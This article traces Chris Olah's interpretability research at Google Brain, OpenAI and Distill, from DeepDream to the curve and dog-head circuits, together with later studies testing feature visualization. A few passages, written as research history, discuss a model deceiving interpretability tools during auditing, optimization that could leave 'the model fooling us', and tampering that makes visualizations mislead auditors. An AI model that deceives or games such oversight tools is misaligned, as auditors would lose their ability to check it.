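# Chris Olah's interpretability research before Anthropic: feature visualization and circuits at Google Brain, OpenAI and Distill

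## From DeepDream to the Circuits thread, and the three claims it made

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Between 2015 and December 2020, first at Google Brain (a deep-learning research group at Google) and then at OpenAI, Olah and a changing set of collaborators tried to find out what the individual parts of image-recognition networks compute. This was interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. Much of that field looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, or for a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to one decision. Olah and his collaborators instead studied one network neuron by neuron, and by 2020 they were identifying small algorithms in the numbers it had learned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt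 a systematic programme of this kind, though he admits that his view is influenced by having worked at the same three companies as Olah.

### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Most of this work concerns a single classifier, InceptionV1 (or GoogLeNet). Its 1,000 labels, about a hundred of them kinds of dog, come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nobody wrote rules for telling one breed from another. During training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts millions of numbers, most of them the network's weights, to reduce the error.

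The picture enters the network as three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and passes through a stack of layers made up of neurons. A neuron here is one learned detector that the network runs at every position of the image, and its activation at a position measures how strongly it responds there. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the detector, which they call a channel. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each detector once. Its layers have names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, so "3b:379" means neuron 379 in mixed3b.

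A neuron's activation depends on the layer before it. The network takes the earlier activations in a small patch around the position, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For neuron j at position (x, y):

a_j(x, y) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_(u,v) w_ji(u, v) · a_i(x+u, y+v))

Here i runs over the neurons of the earlier layer, (u, v) runs over the places in the patch, and b_j is a learned constant. With a patch of five by five, a grid of 25 weights links each pair of neurons. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one from that place in the patch, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. One neuron in mixed4c, for example, detects cars: as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe it, wheels at the bottom of the patch and car windows at the top make it fire. (Many connections in InceptionV1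 go through an extra narrowing step. The authors multiply the two sets of weights together and accept that this ignores one cut-off at zero.)

Researchers had long looked at the weights of the first layer, because the inputs there are colours and it is easy to see what each weight acts on. In deeper layers, a weight can't be interpreted until someone knows what the neurons it connects detect. In a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. The comparison explains why the research spent several years on what neurons respond to before turning to the weights.

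At any one position, a layer's activations form a vector of numbers, a. A direction is a weighted combination of these numbers, v · a = Σ_i v_i a_i. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one v_i equal to 1 and the rest zero. Directions are needed because the properties that people have names for do not always correspond to single neurons. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

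### The people and the dates

Olah came to the field without a degree. He told Wiblin, in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), that his internship at Google Brain lasted two years, and that he spent much of it trying to see inside neural networks with methods that mostly failed. Then Alex Mordvintsev, also at Google, found the first DeepDream results. The method alters a picture step by step so that the neurons in a chosen layer respond more strongly, and the pictures fill with dog-like creatures and psychedelic colours. Olah dropped all his other projects to work on it. Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka published the work on Google's research blog in 2015.

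The images became famous, but by Olah's account the team did not understand what it had found. He compared DeepDream to the piece of distorted glass that someone must have held up before microscopes existed. Some results hinted at something more useful. When he applied the method to single output labels, the images for a barbell included arms. In November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published a more disciplined version of the method in "Feature Visualization", generating images to excite one chosen neuron or direction at a time.

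*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed in March 2018. It combined those images with attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network contributed to a later neuron or to the output, and presented both in interactive displays. According to its contribution notes, many of the ideas came from demonstrations Mordvintsev made in 2015, which Olah generalised in 2017 and extended with attribution. Arvind Satyanarayan built most of the final interfaces, with design input from Shan Carter. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were Lucid's main authors; Lucid is the underlying software library.

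Olah moved from Google Brain to OpenAI between March 2018 and March 2019. The March 2018 article still thanks Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean for the supportive environment at Google Brain. In March 2019, Olah and Schubert published *Introducing Activation Atlases* on OpenAI's site and thanked "our co-authors at Google". One of those co-authors, Carter (2019), announced the same work for Google in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Olah told Wiblin that he wanted to build a group around his own, rather idiosyncratic, idea of interpretability and to share results while the work was still in progress, and that he and his managers agreed Google was probably not the best place for that. He founded the Clarity team at OpenAI.

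In 2018 Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons from their weights, and wrote tools for doing so. The notes to *Zoom In* divide the credit for what followed among several people. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern in the weights. Nick Cammarata took it to much larger and deeper circuits, and studied curve detectors in detail. Schubert analysed the neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine pattern. Michael Petrov, Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the infrastructure. Olah wrote most of the essay's text and advised throughout. Chelsea Voss, whom *Zoom In* thanks for conversations about systems biology, was later lead author of two articles in the series.

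That series, the Circuits thread, opened with *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. Olah led the Clarity team until December 2020 and then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Five of the thread's nine articles came out after he left, between January and April 2021. They covered high-low frequency detectors, curve circuits, ways of visualizing weights, branch specialization and weight banding. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks", a study of OpenAI's image-and-caption model CLIP, appeared in March 2021. All of these report work from the OpenAI period.

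Olah did this work partly out of curiosity about programs that no human knows how to write, and partly for safety. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* closes with the hope that interpretability will give people meaningful oversight of AI systems and help them build systems that are fair, safe and aligned. The fullest account of his views on safety from these years is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned that it was an interpretation. In that account, the most important use of interpretability is auditing. Developers would inspect a model before release, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and try again. This works only as long as the model is not actively deceiving the tools. The next two uses are designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving a model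 feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. The last is "microscope AI", where people learn from what a model has learned without letting it act in the world, which Olah thought was unlikely to be competitive.

### Distill and the thread format

Nearly all of this work appeared in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah co-founded and edited with Carter and, from 2018, Satyanarayan. It ran informally for some months before its formal launch, which Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)* dates to March 2017. Articles were web pages with interactive diagrams, and some linked to code notebooks that let readers repeat an experiment in the browser within minutes. The founders hoped that a real journal would win academic credit for explanations and visualizations that do not fit into a PDF. The journal stayed small, with 12 papers by August 2018, and its volunteer editors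 could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single one (Distill, 2018).

A Distill thread was a growing collection of short articles on one narrow topic, with invited criticism from experts in neighbouring fields and an open Slack channel. It was looser than a normal Distill paper. According to Olah's 2020 talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the circuits channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and some ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to admit, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill told readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research.

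Olah was an editor of Distill, which published these articles, and critics complained that the journal ran too many articles by its own editors. As a precaution, Justin Gilmer served as acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which also had three reviewers, and Phillip Isola was acting editor for the activation atlas paper. The Circuits thread had lighter review by design, so tests by outsiders matter more for its claims than they would after ordinary peer review.

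In July 2021 the editors put Distill on hiatus, at first for a year and then indefinitely. Olah and three others drafted the notice (Distill, 2021), in which the editors reported burnout among the volunteers. They also gave up the journal's founding theory, because institutions open to unusual work would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones had not changed their stance.

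### The three claims

*Zoom In* starts from the history of science. Microscopes let people see cells, and the result was a new field with new objects of study, which is more than a sharper zoology. Olah and colleagues asked whether neural networks might be at a similar, if more modest, point, and put forward three claims that would justify such a field if they were true:

1. "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." Researchers can study and understand these features rigorously.
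2. "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." Researchers can study and understand circuits rigorously too.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

The list is modeled on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. The third, that cells form freely as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative, but they saw value in stating a strong version of something they might believe, even if it could be false. They meant the claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to study them, and the advice could be useful even where the descriptions are wrong.

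The essay's glossary defines a "feature" as any single number computed from the input. Under that definition every direction is a feature, and the first claim is nearly empty. The more substantial claim is that the features in a network are typically meaningful, so that each responds to a property someone could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Many researchers doubted this in 2020. Some had argued that image networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns people cannot see, and others that neurons which look interpretable may have been misread. In response, the authors cited the thousands of hours they had spent studying individual neurons. In slides from that year, Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons as understood "quite well", with coverage of around 80 per cent in the early layers. The authors acknowledged that polysemantic neurons were an exception.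 They suspected that the network was storing features across shared neurons, which they named superposition, but they had no method yet for finding the right directions in such a layer and could only hope that someone would "unfold" it.

The second claim is the easiest to test. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they change its weights, and a failed prediction means the explanation is wrong. The tradeoff is narrow scope, since understanding a dozen neurons is little help in predicting what the whole network will do.

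The authors said they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, universality. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several networks with different architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier studies had found strongly correlated neurons in different networks, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also correlate without being the same feature. To demonstrate universality properly, researchers would need to find matching features across several layers of several networks, connected by the same pattern of weights. The authors wrote that circuits research could survive without universality, but not without the other two claims. Without universality, though, researchers would have to pick a few important models, study each from scratch, and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

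## Evidence from generated images, and tests of it on people

Olah and his collaborators at first relied on images to support the claim that a network's features are typically meaningful. They generated an image for each neuron, compared it with photographs that activate the neuron, and judged what the neuron detects. How far to trust these judgements depends on how the images are made and whether people who have seen them can predict what the neurons will do.

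### Generating an image for a neuron

For any picture, a program can calculate how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a given activation. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. In feature visualization the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the picture. It starts from random noise and repeats one step many times:

image ← image + step size × ∂(objective)/∂(image)

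In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe several choices for the objective, which is the quantity to increase. It can be a neuron's activation at one position or, as in most of their images, its activation across all positions. Using the squared activations of a whole layer gives DeepDream. To get an image for an output label such as "barbell", they increased the label's raw score rather than its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other labels less likely.

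Adjusting an image only to maximise a neuron's activation fills it with noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah and his co-authors thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong. They only partly understood why the patterns form. Some layers skip positions or keep only the largest activation in each patch. When the program traces the gradient back through these layers, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, and a checkerboard pattern builds up in the image.

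Most earlier papers on the subject had offered some way to suppress the noise. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image a little at every step reduces noise, but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step favours patterns that survive small movements. Learned priors constrain the image much more, using a second network trained on photographs to restrict the search to realistic pictures. The results can look almost photographic, but it is unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network. Olah's team avoided learned priors for that reason.

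The main technical contribution of "Feature Visualization" was a change of coordinates. Any picture is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and in ordinary photographs the coarse waves carry most of the energy. The paper's method adjusts the strengths of these waves (the Fourier basis) instead of the pixels, and scales them so that fine detail changes more slowly. It also removes the correlation between red, green and blue, as measured in the training photographs. None of this alters which images score highest, but it changes the steps the program takes and so the image it ends up with. Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient made a radical difference. Olah reinterpreted this technique as adaptive gradient descent (in which the step size adjusts along the way) in a different basis, and the two developed it together.

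The full procedure ran for 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees in either direction, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped the padding. The images kept improving when the program ran far longer. A feature visualization is therefore the image these rules produce after a set number of steps, and it only approximates the image that activates the neuron most.

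"Feature Visualization" argues that optimizing an image separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Searching ImageNet for the photographs with the highest activations would be simpler, but dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone can't easily show which of the two a neuron responds to. An image built from noise should contain only what raises the activation.

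Photographs have an advantage of their own, which is variety. Optimization tends to produce one extreme example, and a neuron may respond to several kinds of thing. To get round this, the authors generated several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image a, they computed a matrix G_a whose entry for neurons i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. It records which neurons respond together, wherever in the image they do so. The diversity term is

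C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, written out as vectors. Neuron 4a:143 shows why this matters. A single visualization has eyes and downward curves, and suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set includes images without eyes and one with upward curves, which points to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed that reading, and among them was a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The diversity term can also introduce irrelevant eyes or make images differ in unnatural ways.

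The same method works for any direction in a layer. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. Olah and his coauthors acknowledged that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any directions are especially meaningful.

### From one neuron to one decision

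An image of what a neuron detects does not explain why the network called a particular photograph a Labrador. To help explain this, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* paired every activation in a layer with the visualization of its neuron and sorted the pairs by activation strength. Ian Johnson and Olah called the result a semantic dictionary. At one position in a photograph of a dog, it turns a list of numbers into a row of pictures showing a floppy ear, a snout and fur. The article favors pictures over words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

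A strong activation may still have little influence on the answer, so the article added attribution. Its estimate of a neuron's contribution to an output score y is the activation times the gradient:

attribution_i = a_i × ∂y/∂a_i

In an invented example, if a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3 and raising it by one unit would raise the Labrador score by 0.4 (its gradient), its attribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A snout neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1 has an attribution of 0.5, so the floppy-ear neuron contributes more even though the snout neuron is more active. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, or for all the neurons at one position taken together.

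A person would need hours to go through every neuron that slightly affects one output. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" therefore uses non-negative matrix factorization to combine neurons into groups. It arranges a layer's activations into a table with one row per position and one column per neuron, then approximates that table by the product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries. One small table defines each group as a weighted mixture of neurons, and the other gives each group's strength at each position. A reader can then follow a few groups instead of hundreds of neurons, but the groups fit only the image they come from and must be recomputed for each new one.

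The authors acknowledged that other researchers had found several attribution methods unreliable, and they wondered whether the idea itself might be flawed, since outputs can depend on interactions between inputs. In an invented example, a score is the product of two activations that rise from zero to 2 and 3. If the first finishes rising before the second starts, the score stays at zero until the second rises, so all 6 points are attributed to the second. If the order is reversed, they are attributed to the first. The authors argued that attribution is sound between adjacent layers, where the relation is nearly linear. Over longer distances, they relied on their experience that attribution to the output is more consistent from high-level features than from pixels.

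They also considered using these displays in training, so that people could reward a model for reaching the right answer for the right reasons. They worried that developers would then be optimizing the model to look good in the display, which might end with "the model fooling us".

### Activation atlases and Microscope

Semantic dictionaries cover one photograph at a time. For an overview of a whole layer, Carter and four co-authors ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activations at one random position from each. An algorithm placed similar activations close together on a plane. The researchers then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image for each average. In the resulting atlas of layer mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Each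 cell also carries the label that it most supports on average.

An atlas contains only what occurs in the sample, and its layout depends on somewhat arbitrary settings. Still, atlases led to testable predictions. Comparing the labels "grey whale" and "great white shark", the researchers noticed a detector that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 images each. About two in five images switched to the intended label, and about half did when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. They had picked these comparisons by hand, and patches designed by an optimization program work far more reliably. But people found these patches by reading the atlas, so their success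 is better evidence of understanding than a judgement that an image looks like a shark.

Microscope, which OpenAI launched in April 2020, was a public catalogue of such images. Schubert, Petrov and Carter were its main contributors. It covered every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers), including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. InfoQ (2020) reported that, for each neuron, it could display visualizations, photographs that strongly activated the neuron, and responses to families of synthetic images. Every neuron had its own link, so a reader could check a claim about neuron 4c:447 in seconds. The announcement is still online, but the catalogue it links to may no longer work.

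### Can people predict a neuron from its picture?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what excites a neuron. Participants saw nine images that excite an InceptionV1 neuron strongly and nine that excite it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images made by the 2017 method, and 92% after seeing real photographs. They were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%.

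The synthetic images were informative, but less so than photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. The comparison could favour photographs because the questions were about photographs. Borowski and colleagues responded that people want explanations of how a network treats natural inputs, and that freedom from natural images was supposed to be the method's strength. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary cases, because the two photographs in each question came from opposite extremes of activation.

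Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference in participants' performance between hand-picked neurons and random ones, which bears on an old suspicion that researchers publish only the neurons with the best-looking images. *Feature Visualization* also addresses this suspicion, with an appendix of images for every neuron in nine layers of InceptionV1. Experts in the Borowski study did no better than lay participants.

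The scores may overstate how informative both kinds of image are. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a control on a similar task with two other networks, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, people still chose correctly more often with photographs (73%) than with generated images (about 65%).

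Unlike these studies, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the argument about causes directly. If a synthetic image isolates what makes a neuron fire, people who have seen it should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the neuron's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites an InceptionV1 neuron and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. They placed one square to reduce the activation as much as possible and the other to reduce it as little as possible. The 323 crowdworkers had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

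| What participants saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs and synthetic images together | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Simple rules that use no reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered, reached 63% accuracy. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so the crowdworkers' carelessness is unlikely to explain the results. The squares were a crude intervention, and a finer one might reveal a difference between the methods. The experiment found no sign that synthetic images carry the special causal information that was the main reason for preferring them.

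### When the picture and the neuron come apart

People might do poorly because they misread good pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined whether the pictures themselves can be wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images generated by feature visualization. The circuit's output unit copied a feather detector when given a photograph and a doughnut detector when given a generated image. Anyone who visualized the unit would therefore see doughnuts, although it responded to feathers in photographs. By repeating the circuit across the last layer, the researchers shuffled all the layer's visualizations, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

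A second trick needed no classifier. Feature visualization drives activations far above the range that photographs produce, so the researchers modified another network, ResNet-50, by adding units that stay at zero until an activation exceeds that range. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require someone to tamper with the model, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely happen. The possibility matters for auditing, the use of interpretability Olah valued most in 2019, because an outside auditor who relied on these images would be trusting whoever built the model.

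Their check on the ordinary InceptionV1 is more troubling for the research itself. They generated images for output labels and compared the activations they caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. On a scale where two photographs of one class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0, the generated images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Similarity rose only in the last third. The check covered output labels, whereas Olah's team mostly studied neurons inside the network. Some of the mismatch may also be harmless, since photographs of one class share backgrounds that a visualization is meant to leave out. But backgrounds don't easily explain scores near 0 in layers that detect textures and object parts.

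Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extreme images can predict its response to other images. Someone who knows exactly which images excite a unit most and least, and the two activations, can guess the midpoint for any new image and never be wrong by more than half the range. No other method using the same knowledge can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the function is a neural network, because another network can share those two extremes and behave differently everywhere else. The proof doesn't show that neurons in trained networks are this unpredictable, and the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured suggests that many are not.

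The best reply to all these results is that Olah's team also used photographs. The 2017 article set them beside its visualizations and used them to correct the reading of 4a:143. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* later explained that the team had inspected photographs across the whole range of activation for that article. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to explore and other methods to confirm, though they note that people can manipulate a model's top-activating photographs as well. The reply defends the team's conclusions better than it defends the synthetic images, because in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic images together did no better than people who saw photographs alone.

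### Tests and replacements since 2025

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that the 2017 recipe gives repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on the newer and larger networks, including vision transformers, that have largely replaced networks like InceptionV1. Their method adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same spread of values as those from real reference photographs, rather than maximizing the activation. The images are easier to recognize, but they now depend on a choice of photographs. This brings back the problem of separating a feature from things that merely appear alongside it, as grass often does with a bird's beak. Görgün and colleagues counter this by weighting each activation by an attribution score, so the image is only as reliable as those scores.

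Other recent work still tests people but changes the images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the occlusion task that compared Olah's method with a newer one, MACO, using 174 participants and three networks. Both the network and the type of visualization significantly affected how often people chose correctly. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints may add their own bias, and proposes replacing them with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. This is again a learned prior, so the 2017 concern about what comes from the prior applies to it too.

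In the largest of these studies, Colin and colleagues no longer treated synthetic images as an explanation by themselves. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on features from six vision transformers. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for an ordinary classifier and 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose model that learns without labels. Other participants described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest both on locating features and on agreement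 between people's descriptions.

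## Evidence from single neurons and their weights in one network

When Olah and his collaborators described neurons as detectors of ears or dog heads, sceptics could offer the simpler explanation that the neurons might respond to a texture that usually comes with the object. Olah used neuron 4b:409 as an example in his 2020 slides. The photographs that excite it are full of dog heads, but many of the same photographs would also excite a neuron that detects snouts or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Olah and colleagues thought part of the trouble was that researchers had no clear way to express the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

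Nick Cammarata, Olah and others in the Clarity team chose curve detectors to try to settle at least one case. Nearly everyone accepted that networks learn edge detectors in their first layer, but many doubted the claims about ears and faces. Curves fall between the two. A program can draw them easily, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can follow their connections back to the input. InceptionV1 is trained only to label photographs, so nothing in its training directly rewards curve detection.

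### What the curve neurons respond to

The team studied ten neurons in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels and has its own preferred orientation. Calling such a neuron a curve detector implies that curves themselves cause it to fire, whatever their colour or texture, and that it has no important second function. The team also claimed that the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

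"Zoom In" gives seven arguments for these claims. None is specific to curves, so other researchers can apply them to other neurons. Four concern what the neurons respond to. One of these four is that feature visualization always produces curves, even when the optimization includes a term that rewards variety. The team took this as proof of a causal link, but that looks too strong given later experiments in which synthetic images helped people no more than photographs did.

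The argument from photographs rests mainly on neuron 3b:379. This neuron's total averages about −200 before the network replaces negative totals with zero, and it fires in about 11% of cases. The team sampled photographs at random from every level of activation. The highest levels showed clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation. At lower levels, the curves were too flat or slightly turned, and photographs near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arcs. The most negative totals came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This gradual decline is better evidence than the top photographs alone, because a neuron's most extreme images reveal little about how it responds to other images.

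Attribution suggests that neuron 3b:379 detects curves rather than clocks, although many of the photographs that excite it most strongly show clocks. Between adjacent layers, attribution is exact because the neuron's total is a sum of each earlier neuron's activation times its weight. When the team turned these contributions into images, the images showed the curves in the photographs.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and unrelated images. His labels matched the high activations well, but at lower activations the neuron fired for many images he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Attribution images revealed faint curves in many of them. After hundreds of images, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team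 suggested that the neuron was better than he was at finding curves in these cases. That may be right, but the argument is partly circular because the attribution images depend on the network's earlier detectors. A second person's labels would have been a more independent check.

Weak activations are a harder problem. The neuron usually does not fire, and when it does, it usually fires weakly. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary frequency plot, and the neuron seems to fire weakly or not at all even on most images labelled as curves. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors and did not publish the usual measures of a detector's accuracy. Instead, it multiplied each level of activation by its frequency, which gives that level's share of the neuron's average output. In an invented example, an activation of 200 in one image out of a hundred adds 2 to the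 average, and an activation of 10 in ten images out of a hundred adds 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team thought the other 45% came from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The 55% figure is consistent with a curve detector, but it is far from showing that the neuron does nothing else.

Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the program that draws them sets their orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour made little difference, and neither did filling in the shape. Corners activated the neurons less than curves did, and rounding off a corner increased the response. But barely visible changes in a curve could move an activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile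 and found the same fault in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. A researcher who knows which angle of curve a neuron prefers can therefore predict roughly how it will respond to such curves in general, but not how it will respond to a particular drawing.

The fourth argument comes from rotating photographs. As a curve turns, one detector's response fades while the next one's rises, which suggests that they detect the same thing at different angles. The detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Neurons that respond to two curve orientations help to fill these gaps.

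### How the weights build a curve detector

The other three arguments concern the weights. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, and those in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights links each earlier curve detector to each later one. When both prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later neuron thus adds up evidence that a correctly oriented piece of curve lies at each point along the arc.

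If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the response. This may explain why curve detectors in mixed3b don't respond to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3a respond weakly. When the two orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the orientations match better.

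The whole pattern turns with the detector. Write w_ji(u, v) for the weight from early detector i to later detector j at place (u, v) in the patch, and let R be a rotation that takes each detector to the one with the correspondingly turned orientation. Then, roughly,

w_(Rj)(Ri)(R(u, v)) ≈ w_ji(u, v)

Olah's team called this property equivariance. It saves a lot of work, because anyone who understands one grid also understands its rotated copies. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said it simplified the curve circuit by a factor of 50.

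The sixth argument is based on the next layer, where neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors as expected. Some neurons in that layer are harder to classify. Photographs show that neuron 4a:406, for example, responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, but without the photographs it looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses at two other angles.

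Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights leading to the curve detectors that anything other than curves makes them fire, but they acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. A neuron adds up its inputs, so many small weights could matter together even if each is negligible alone.

The seventh argument partly answers this worry. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with hand-written weights. Olah made the original version and Cammarata extended it. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. These neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's do, across a range of radii and orientations. Olah also told Wiblin that researchers could replace the part of the original network they had understood with a hand-written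 chunk of this kind.

The hand-written weights are the best evidence in the whole programme that someone had understood part of a trained network. The researchers would not have been able to choose them from a vague or mistaken account of curves. The result shows that the algorithm they described is enough to produce curve detectors, but not whether InceptionV1's own neurons do anything more. Drawn curves are a poor test of that, because the unexplained small weights might matter only in cluttered real photographs.

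### Dog heads and out-of-focus backgrounds

Success with curves might not carry over to objects. The main example for objects is a circuit that recognizes dog heads across four layers of InceptionV1. Over three of the layers, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right. At each step the two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. In the last step, neurons that take input from both sets respond to a head facing either way.

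The weights also encode where each part should be. The head detector excites a neuron for a right-facing head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. When the left and right sets combine, their weights extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts end up in the same place. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a much cruder method could have worked, such as detecting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also noted that some more direct connections bypass these sets.

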